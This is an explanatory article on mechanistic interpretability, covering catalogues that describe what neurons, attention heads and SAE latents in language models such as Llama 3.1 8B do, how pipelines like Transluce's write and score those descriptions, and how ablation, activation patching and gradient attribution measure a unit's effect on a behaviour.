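# Using catalogues of what neural network units do to locate the cause of a behaviour

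## Units, behaviours and the search for a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and no engineer decides what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They pick something a model does, such as choosing the wrong verb, and look for the parts of the network that produce it.

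A neural network has a great many units, which are parts that researchers can examine and alter separately. Some research groups have labelled these units in advance in a functional catalogue, which gives each one a short description of what it does, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning". Someone who wants to explain a behaviour could search the descriptions and test only the likely units. However, a description of what a unit usually responds to may be a poor guide to its effect on a particular answer.

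### One question inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automatically describing the inner workings of models, uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. The prompt is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" followed by the word "Answer:".

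The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The width means that each token position has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a stored list for that token, and each layer adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream as the running sum of all component outputs so far, so the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of that layer's attention block and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

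The attention block moves information between positions using 32 attention heads that work in parallel. At the last position, after "Answer:", each head computes a weight for every position up to and including its own, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the residual stream at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. Only the heads can carry information about "Dallas" to that position, where the answer has to appear.

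The MLP block works on one position at a time and contains 14,336 neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the formula for this model:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

The letter z stands for the 4,096 numbers in the stream just before the MLP block, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of the neuron's weights. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron acts as a detector, and its activation, which can be positive or negative, determines what multiple of another fixed list of 4,096 numbers is added to the stream.

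After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt the right token is "Austin", and *ADAG* lists "Texas", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas" among its competitors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because every component only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP block and the starting list. A rescaling step complicates this slightly. The sum covers only direct contributions, but a neuron in an early layer can also change the answer by changing what later units do.

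Neurons and heads are part of a model's architecture, but sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents have to be learned. Researchers record the model's activity and train a second, smaller network to reconstruct it from a large stock of directions, with only a few in use at any moment. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes this as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the activity x is approximately a constant b plus a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its own activation fᵢ. Each direction is a latent. Researchers use latents because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take part in several unrelated functions, and the hope is that latents will be cleaner. However, the reconstruction is only approximate, and whatever the latents miss is left as an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also found that on a standard grammar test, plain neurons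 gave explanations as compact as latents did.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

A behaviour is something a model does that researchers can measure. "The model knows grammar" does not qualify. In the grammar test that Arora and colleagues used, the model receives the words "The parents" and the researchers compare the logits of two possible next words:

logit difference = logit("are") − logit("is")

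A positive value means that the model prefers the correct verb. They then run the matching input "The parent", for which "is" would be correct. The two inputs differ in little besides grammatical number, so units whose activations change between them are probably related to number. Harder versions put other words between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each type of sentence, they search for the relevant units on 300 such pairs and check the result on 40 others.

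The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes one word about 7.4 times as probable as the other. A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference is also useful in practice because many units raise both logits at once, for example when a verb is expected. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the score for a single output word mixes several such influences, and that contrasting it with an alternative helps to separate them.

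The choice of alternative affects which units are picked out. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" minus "Texas" should mostly pick out units involved in naming a capital instead of a state. "Austin" minus "Atlanta" compares two state capitals, so it should mostly pick out units involved in getting from Dallas to the right state. Two people explaining "the Dallas answer" could therefore find different units and both be right. For this reason, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that careful study of the behaviour is part of the search for its mechanism.

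Many behaviours, such as flattery over a long conversation, cannot be measured as the difference between two tokens' scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods explain the choice of one specific token, and that computations spread over many generated tokens remain hard to identify and summarise.

### Responding, affecting and producing

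Once researchers have a measurement, they can ask which units respond to something, which units affect the output, and how units work together to produce it. People easily confuse these questions, and using a catalogue makes this more likely.

Researchers can find out which units respond to an input by observation alone. They run the model on many texts, record the activations, and see which neurons are active on "Dallas". This establishes a correlation, but a network's activity can contain information that plays no part in the answer. Ferrando and colleagues warn that even reading such information very accurately is no evidence that the model uses it.

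To learn which units affect the output, researchers have to intervene on them, for instance by ablation (replacing a unit's activity with zero or an average), or estimate their effects by attribution, usually from gradients. A neuron that is strongly active on "Dallas" may have no effect on how likely the model is to answer "Austin" rather than "Texas". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of what causes a unit to activate from explanations of what its activation causes downstream.

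A list of influential units does not describe a mechanism, because it leaves out how the units are organised. Williams and colleagues, following the philosophy of science, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. In the Dallas case, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode separate steps, such as the step from the city to its state, and changed the model's output by raising or lowering those neurons' activity. An explanation of the behaviour also has to include which sets feed into which.

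A circuit is a proposal about such a mechanism. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced it as a subgraph of the network, with features connected by weights. Arora and colleagues use units as nodes and edges to represent causal influence, and they count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Both nodes and edges may change with the input.

Groups of units need their own tests. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) counts a group of neurons as necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's next-token probabilities, and as sufficient if ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves those probabilities largely unchanged. In one example, six neurons in six layers, together with four that are always on, were enough to keep the prediction almost intact. The median divergence from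 the original probabilities was 0.053, where 0 means no change.

### The size of the search

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. It also has 1,024 attention heads, and any latents that researchers train add to the number of units.

Testing the neurons one at a time is feasible, but it can miss two units that make up for each other's loss, because removing either one alone may change nothing. Finding such units requires testing combinations, and the neurons form about 105 billion pairs and some 16 quadrillion triples. At a thousand tests a second, a single prompt would take under eight minutes for the single neurons, more than three years for the pairs and about half a million years for the triples.

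Sometimes only a small fraction of a model's units matter to a behaviour. In the subject-verb test, Arora and colleagues reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly with around 200 neurons, roughly one in 2,300, so a random sample of a thousand neurons would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. A catalogue might make the search much more efficient than random sampling. The alternative is attribution, which gives every neuron a rough score for the behaviour at once.

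### Label once, consult often

The argument for a catalogue is that it saves work, since researchers can label every unit once and then consult the labels whenever they need to explain a behaviour. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes one simple approach to interpretability research, which is to first find out what the individual neurons and attention heads are doing. OpenAI released the paper with a dataset of explanations, which it called imperfect, for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, did the same for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, and presented the database as a way to investigate arbitrary behaviours. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers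 have also written descriptions for attention heads, SAE latents and whole circuits.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish work that starts from the units and looks for their roles from work that starts from a role and looks for the units that fill it. The proposal combines the two by first describing the role of every unit, then searching those descriptions for units that fill a given role. Its weakness is that the descriptions are finished before anyone knows which behaviour they will be needed to explain.

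Catalogue descriptions are also often coarse, naming a broad category when a more precise rule would fit the same unit. Choi and colleagues give several candidate descriptions for one neuron in the last layer of Llama. One is "tokens with specific capitalized letters", with A and B as the main examples, and another lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Predictions from the broad description correlate with the neuron's real activations at 0.28, and predictions from the precise one at 0.86. Someone investigating why the model mishandles the word "stab" would find this neuron under the precise description and probably miss it under the broad one. Broad categories are safer when the searcher is unsure what to look for, because they keep more units under consideration.

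Whoever builds a catalogue chooses how coarse it is. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, into described groups. It tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 as the number of groups, and chose partly by how good and how distinct the descriptions were. Before sorting, it dropped latents that were active on no more than 3 per cent of the samples, so a latent that responds to one sentence in a hundred gets no description.

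Sorting neurons by function predates its use on large language models. Around 2020, Olah and colleagues, who also wrote *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families, such as detectors for colour contrast, lines, curves, fur and the boundaries of objects. "Curve detector" is a broad label, which they made more precise for one layer: each such neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one particular orientation, and somewhat more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The researchers improvised these families. They suspected that some were real, regarded many others as categories of convenience, and had given some neurons only a few minutes' attention.

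Four years later Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. One neuron that the earlier group had been unable to place split into latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Even the curve family, the best studied of all, had gaps, as some latents responded to curves in orientations that no neuron covered. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers selected examples, not a systematic count. Closer study of the individual neurons still would not have filled those gaps in the catalogue, because there was no neuron to label for the missing orientations.

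## How the units of a network are catalogued

People can sort a thousand neurons by eye, as Olah and colleagues did for an image classifier, but language models have far too many. When Choi and colleagues had an expert describe neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by hand, each description took about 3.6 minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 27 years of full-time work to describe the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons. Catalogues of this size therefore depend on software to write the descriptions and, since nobody can check them all, to grade them.

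### From a list of concepts to free text

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, an early automatic method for labelling the neurons of vision models. It uses images in which people have outlined and named objects, materials and textures. A program finds the parts of each image where a neuron is most active and measures how much they overlap with the areas outlined for each concept. It then labels the neuron with the concept that has the greatest overlap, if that overlap is large enough. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from Bau's laboratory, describes similar work on a network that classifies scenes and another that generates them.

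Network Dissection can only label neurons with names from a list that people drew up beforehand. A neuron that responds to something not on the list gets no label or a misleading one. The problem is worse for text, because it is hard to imagine a list that includes everything a language model might respond to.

OpenAI's 2023 catalogue of GPT-2 replaced the list with descriptions written by GPT-4. The researchers gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was strongly active, with the activation written beside each token, and had it describe the neuron in ordinary language. They then had GPT-4 predict the activations from the description, and scored the description by how closely the predictions followed the real values.

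The results were poor. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and is much more optimistic. A preliminary audit of the newer model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, counting the positive and negative side of each neuron separately. This figure depends heavily on how similar two jobs must be to count as one.

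In 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, was still running an adapted version of OpenAI's procedure. The models writing the descriptions included GPT-5 nano, a small model.

### The Transluce pipeline, step by step

Transluce's October 2024 catalogue keeps OpenAI's two roles. The explainer is a language model that writes descriptions of neurons, and the simulator is a language model that predicts activations from those descriptions. Choi and colleagues changed how both worked and had the explainer write many candidate descriptions for each neuron.

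They began with a public set of a million chat conversations and a ten-billion-token sample of web pages, which they cut into pieces of at most 95 tokens. They divided this text into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for a final test. For each neuron, they kept the texts that activated it most, ranking each text by the neuron's highest activation on any single token.

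The catalogue has a separate collection of texts for each neuron's most negative activations. One neuron reaches its lowest values on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its highest on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A single description of both sets would probably have been a vague one about American geography.

The explainer then received 10 to 20 of the collected texts, with brackets around the most active tokens, and wrote a short description to cover them. The brackets worked better than OpenAI's format, which broke up the text by putting a number after every token. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made the descriptions worse, perhaps because they became less varied. Variety was useful because the researchers asked for 25 descriptions of each side of each neuron, using a different selection of texts each time.

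The simulator then tested every description on texts that the explainer had not seen. Given a description and a text, it predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token, as a whole number from 0 to 10. In one training example, it was given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st".

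The simulation score of a description is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations:

r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here pᵢ is the prediction for token i, aᵢ is the neuron's real activation on that token, and p̄ and ā are the averages. The sums run over all the tokens in 25 texts combined. A token raises the score when both values are above their averages or both are below them. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores overall scale, so a simulator that predicted half the true value everywhere would still score 1.

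The 25 texts consist of the 20 that activate the neuron most, taken from the part of the stock set aside for choosing, and five random ones. The random texts serve to penalise broad descriptions. A description such as "English prose" would lead the simulator to predict activity almost everywhere, including in random texts where the neuron is mostly inactive. The catalogue keeps the description with the highest score.

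Training the simulator required accurate descriptions, but none existed yet. The researchers first trained a version on randomly chosen descriptions, good and bad. They used that version to pick out the better descriptions for a new set of neurons, and trained the final simulator on those. They improved the explainer in a similar way, by generating 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and training GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to imitate the best. The untrained explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's results with 50.

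### One neuron with five descriptions

The neuron in Llama's last layer that responds to "ab", "stab" and "CAB" shows why it helps to make several attempts. The texts that activate it most strongly include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. They have no subject in common, but the notice contains "ABLE", the bug report contains "NOTABUG", the Italian sentence contains "stabilito", and the Russian word for "sets" begins with the Cyrillic equivalent of "nab".

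Choi and colleagues print five of the explainer's descriptions. One, about technical information and official documentation, was a fair guess from the bug report and the shareholder notice, but it scored 0.01. Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. It probably came from a selection containing several words like "stable", where the explainer described the words' meaning although the pattern was in their spelling. A description about "specific delimited terms" scored 0.04 and seems to refer to the brackets that the researchers had added to the texts. The other two, about capital letters and word fragments, scored 0.28 and 0.86 respectively.

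A single attempt could have produced any of the five descriptions, and three of them are close to useless. But more attempts also make it more likely that the chosen description fits the 25 scoring texts by chance. The researchers checked for this on 100 random neurons and found that scores fell by only 0.04 on average when the descriptions were scored on the texts reserved for the final test.

### What it cost and how well it scored

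Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and used about 51 billion input tokens and 0.6 billion output tokens. Simulation cost another $5,174 and took 2,891 GPU hours. The total was about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, including both sides. A research group could afford to repeat this for another model of the same size.

Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with those of their human expert, one of the report's authors, on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them, and wrote about three for each neuron. On the final test texts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Sometimes the two descriptions were almost the same. For the reinforcement learning neuron, the explainer's "technical terms related to reinforcement learning"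 scored 0.83, and the expert's description, which added "outcome measures" among its examples, scored 0.74.

The simulator had learned from descriptions much like the ones it was grading, so it may have scored them too generously. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not trained for the task. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34. The ranking of automated descriptions over expert ones is therefore fairly believable, but the figure of 0.61 depends a good deal on the simulator. The rise from OpenAI's 0.151 does not measure how much the descriptions improved, because the simulator, the model under study and the texts all changed too.

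Even taken at face value, an average correlation of 0.61 corresponds to only about 37 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores also vary widely around that average. They decline from the first layer to the eleventh and then recover. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two, they form two clusters, so the catalogue describes some neurons there well and others badly. It is therefore worth checking the score beside each description.

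A more basic limitation is that the explainer reads only the texts that activate a neuron most, so its descriptions cover only the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a neuron with a high attribution for a behaviour was only moderately active at the time. Its description could then be accurate about its strongest activations but miss the texts under investigation. They noted that the pipeline could also describe weaker activations, but left this for later.

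### Other ways to describe a neuron

Another weakness is that a single phrase has to cover everything a neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this with several cooperating language model agents, which break a neuron's activations into small elements of meaning, group these into distinct senses and describe each sense separately. The agents then compare each description with the neuron's real activations and revise it. The resulting descriptions predicted activations better than those from single-pass methods.

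Goodfire went further and had research agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced which earlier units drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity by the job it was doing. Most neurons had only one job, or one that mattered much more than the rest. Given the agents' description of a neuron, a language model could tell a passage that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is easier than predicting the activation at every token, so the figure is not comparable with Transluce's 0.61.

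Most catalogues describe what activates a neuron, which can leave out what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of the neuron does not mention John, so someone looking for the source of a mistaken "John" would not find the neuron by searching for the name.

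A catalogue can also be built the other way round, from the model's outputs. The *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when the output of each of its 442,368 neurons in turn was pushed up and then down. About 4 per cent of the 884,736 replies described the model as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." Another language model sorted and labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels.

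This catalogue records effects directly, but under unusual conditions. It uses one prompt, and the strongest intervention adds a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer. A single neuron probably never contributes nearly that much in ordinary use. The labels therefore describe how a neuron can change the model's output under these conditions, which may have little to do with its role in a normal answer.

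### Why attention heads need other methods

The Transluce pipeline works because a neuron has a single activation at each token, which is easy to predict and to use for ranking texts. An attention head outputs a vector instead of a single number, so a full description would have to cover both where the head attends and what it passes on from there.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool Anthropic built for studying attention heads and explains why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. A head's output can vary in many independent directions. The head combines two separate calculations, one that matches positions with each other and one that determines what information moves between them. It also operates across the entire context, so a short excerpt around the most active token may leave out relevant text.

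One way around the difficulty is to choose a known pattern and measure how closely each head follows it. The standard example is induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B, which helps the model predict B again. A head's induction score is the average attention weight it gives to that earlier B across all such repetitions in ordinary text. A similar measure, the prefix score, uses repeated strings of random tokens.

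*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 192 attention heads. Sorting the heads by induction score puts the likely induction heads at the top. In a text that repeats the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata", one of these heads attends, at each fragment of the name, to whatever followed that fragment the previous time.

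Unlike a written description, the induction score has an exact meaning and needs no language model to interpret it. However, it counts only exact repetitions of a token, so it misses looser matches. Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that match translations of a word or opposites, for example. One of them attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem, as if the rhyme were a repetition. A high score also does not rule out that the head has other, unrelated jobs. One head in their case studies had three unrelated jobs, though it was not an induction head.

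### Reading a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, label heads with a method they call MAPS, which calculates a head's function from its weights without running the model on any text.

Each head has a matrix, W_VO, that turns the residual stream at an attended position into the head's output. On its own this matrix is unreadable, because its rows and columns do not correspond to words. Elhelo and Geva therefore multiply it on both sides by matrices that do:

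M = E × W_VO × U

E contains the starting list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and U is the matrix that converts the stream into logits. The result is a matrix with a row and a column for every token. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". Llama 3.1 has 128,000 tokens, so the matrix for a single head has about 16 billion entries.

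A head's relation score for countries and capitals is the share of country–capital pairs in a list for which the capital is among the k highest entries in the country's row of M. For most relations, k is 25 in the Llama models and 10 in the others, which have smaller vocabularies. A head that has the right capital among the top 25 for 30 of 100 countries scores 0.30. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15, a threshold chosen after comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones. Computing the same score with the signs in M reversed finds heads that suppress an answer.

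The calculation treats a token as if it reached the head straight from the vocabulary, but earlier layers have altered the stream by then. Elhelo and Geva tested whether this matters by running Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "This is a document about England" and computing the same score from what each head actually added. Across heads, the correlation between the two scores was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.45 for linking a work to its location. For giving the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the heads could attend to the rest of the sentence, which suggests that some heads change function with context.

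They also removed the heads with the highest scores by setting their outputs to zero. In one model, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 0.97 to 0, compared with 0.95 when they removed random heads. Performance on control tasks stayed at about 0.9. This is strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model needs for the task. The effect was less specific for other relations. Removing the heads for comparatives, as in "fast" and "faster", cut accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but it also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63, so those heads evidently affect other tasks too. The experiment allowed up to 150 heads to be removed at once in most of the models, so it reveals little about how much any single head contributes.

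Looking up relations finds only the functions that somebody thought to list, the same limitation that Network Dissection had. MAPS therefore also has an open-ended version, which finds the tokens that W_VO amplifies most, collects the strongest entries in their rows and asks GPT-4o to describe the pattern. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, this produced a description for 62 per cent of the heads. Coverage was better in the middle and upper layers, at 60 to 96 per cent. One of the functions that earlier research had not reported extends periods of time, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year".

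These descriptions cover only half of what a head does. MAPS examines W_VO, which determines what the head passes on from a position, but not the separate weights that determine which positions the head attends to. A head could therefore have a high score for capitals and hardly ever attend to the name of a country.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each latent's direction therefore divides into 12 segments, one per head, and the length of a segment indicates how much that head contributes to the latent. For each head, they took the ten latents in which its share was largest and worked out by hand what these had in common. Unlike MAPS, this method uses the head's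 activity on real text, but it requires human judgement for every head. That is manageable for 144 heads but much less so for the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a searcher can consult now

Neuronpedia hosts the largest public collection of such material. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code. In one early experiment, the site invited the public to write descriptions, which language models then scored.

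On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia announced a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. At most about 15 per cent of the neurons can therefore have an explanation. For the rest, the searcher has to work from data such as the texts that activate them. Some neuron catalogues contain only such data. *Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* (Nguyễn, 2024), for example, provides the text snippets that most strongly activate that model's neurons and leaves the reader to interpret them.

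Descriptions are more widely available for SAE latents. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million latents and other directions, and ranks the results by how close their explanations are in meaning to the query. Users can also enter a text and see which latents are most active on it. The 14 sets of latents that Lin and Chanin listed in June 2026 all came with automatically written explanations.

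Catalogues of attention heads contain plenty of data but very little text. Neuronpedia's version of HeadVis covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Lin and Chanin describe entries made up of attention patterns on sample texts, the tokens most involved and various measurements. Neuronpedia's model pages let users rank heads by induction score, attention to the previous token, attention to the current token and how widely they spread their attention. Users can't search the browser for "heads that link countries to capitals" because none of this data is a written description. Elhelo and Geva have released their mappings for the six models they studied, but for any other model users would have to compute the scores first.

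## Measuring a unit's effect by ablation, patching and attribution

Researchers test whether a neuron affects Llama's choice between "are" and "is" after "The parents" by changing the neuron's activity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the logit difference between the two words. They can do this in several ways, and a unit that looks important with one method can look irrelevant with another.

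### What to put in place of a unit's activity

The simplest intervention is zero ablation. Researchers run the model on "The parents" and record the logit difference, then run it again with the neuron's activation held at 0, recomputing all the later layers. The drop in the logit difference shows how far the preference for "are" depends on the neuron contributing anything at all. However, setting the activation to 0 may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to grammar. For example, if a neuron has an activation of about 3 on every text, later layers will have adapted to that constant contribution, and removing it may disrupt them.

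Mean ablation instead holds the activation at its average over a set of texts. The neuron's usual contribution stays, and the model loses only the information carried by the activation's variation between texts. The result depends on which texts go into the average. If they are all sentences that need a verb next, the average activation still makes a verb likely. The test will then find neurons that affect the choice between "is" and "are" but miss those that affect whether the model produces a verb at all.

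Activation patching replaces a unit's activity with the value it takes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Researchers first record the model's activity on "The Louvre is in". They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one unit's activity with its Louvre value, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, the unit carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. If they used an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the second input, they would find units that deal with the language of the text.

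Patching is therefore the most specific of these tests, but it cannot detect units that do the same thing for both inputs. For example, if researchers replace Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads, they will not find the units that make the answer a country.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports another argument for patching, which is that replacing a unit's activity with zero or an average can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. A patched value does occur on some real text, although it may never occur alongside the activity in the rest of the network.

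### Necessary units and sufficient units

Researchers can patch in either direction. To test whether a unit is necessary, they copy its activity from a run on "The parent" into a run on "The parents" and see whether the preference for "are" weakens. To test whether it is sufficient, they copy its activity the other way and see whether a preference for "are" appears after "The parent".

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how far the two results can differ. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of the next word, "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". The comparison input consists of random words. Copying activity from the random-word input into either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so both are necessary. When the model runs on the random words instead, restoring the neuron's original activity is enough to bring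 back "Prize", because that activity already reflects everything computed before it. Restoring only the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who tested only for sufficiency would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

Both properties come in degrees. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured them in Pythia-1B, a small open model, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "key":

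necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_opp)

G is the model's average preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. G_avg is that preference after mean-ablating the chosen units. G_swap is the preference after patching in those units' activity from the matching sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". G_opp is the preference for the original verb form when the model reads that matching sentence in full. It is normally negative because the matching sentence calls for the other form.

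For a set of 18 neurons and one attention head, G was 3.48 and G_avg was 0.76, so the set was 78 per cent necessary. G_swap was −2.29 and G_opp was −3.48, so it was 83 per cent sufficient. Changing the activity of these 19 units therefore had most of the effect that changing the subject of the sentence had.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Another way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it. Arora and colleagues use two scores, both of which earlier researchers had developed:

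faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference. M is the whole model, and C is the model with every unit outside the circuit held at its mean. "Rest" is the model with the circuit's units held at their means and the others left alone, and ∅ is the model with all units ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because it measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so a low score is good.

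Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model still reaches 2 with the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.5. The circuit can then produce nearly all of the behaviour, but the other units can produce half of it without the circuit. Faithfulness can also rise above 1, because some units weaken the behaviour when they are active. Yao and colleagues found neurons that seem to suppress the correct verb form.

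A circuit can be faithful but incomplete when a model has interchangeable units. If either of two units is enough, a circuit needs only one of them to be faithful, and researchers usually want the smaller circuit that leaves out the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains only one connection from each interchangeable set. Chance can determine which connection that is. When they repeated their searches of GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds, the circuits varied more between runs if the search tested only for necessity than if it tested in both directions.

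The scores also depend on the ablation method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that changing the method can substantially alter a circuit's faithfulness. A claim that a circuit is "95 per cent faithful" therefore means little without the ablation method and the set of inputs. Barez and colleagues add that even if a circuit captures the main mechanism, units outside it may still matter in unusual cases.

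### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Each ablation or patch requires its own run of the model, so testing each neuron separately at every token position requires a run for every combination of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion such combinations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

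Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. Let m be the logit difference and a the activation of one neuron. Changing the activation to a′ has the effect

effect = m(a′) − m(a)

If the change is small, m behaves almost like a straight line near a, and its slope there is the gradient ∂m/∂a. The effect is then approximately

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

which is the change in activity times the gradient. For patching, a′ is the activation on the other input. For zero ablation a′ is 0, so the estimated effect is −a × ∂m/∂a, and the neuron's contribution, meaning what the ablation takes away, is a × ∂m/∂a. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes an estimated 0.6 to the logit difference.

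The saving comes from the backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the layers to calculate the gradient for every unit at once. Researchers already use this calculation to train models. For a pair of inputs, they need two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, however many units the model has.

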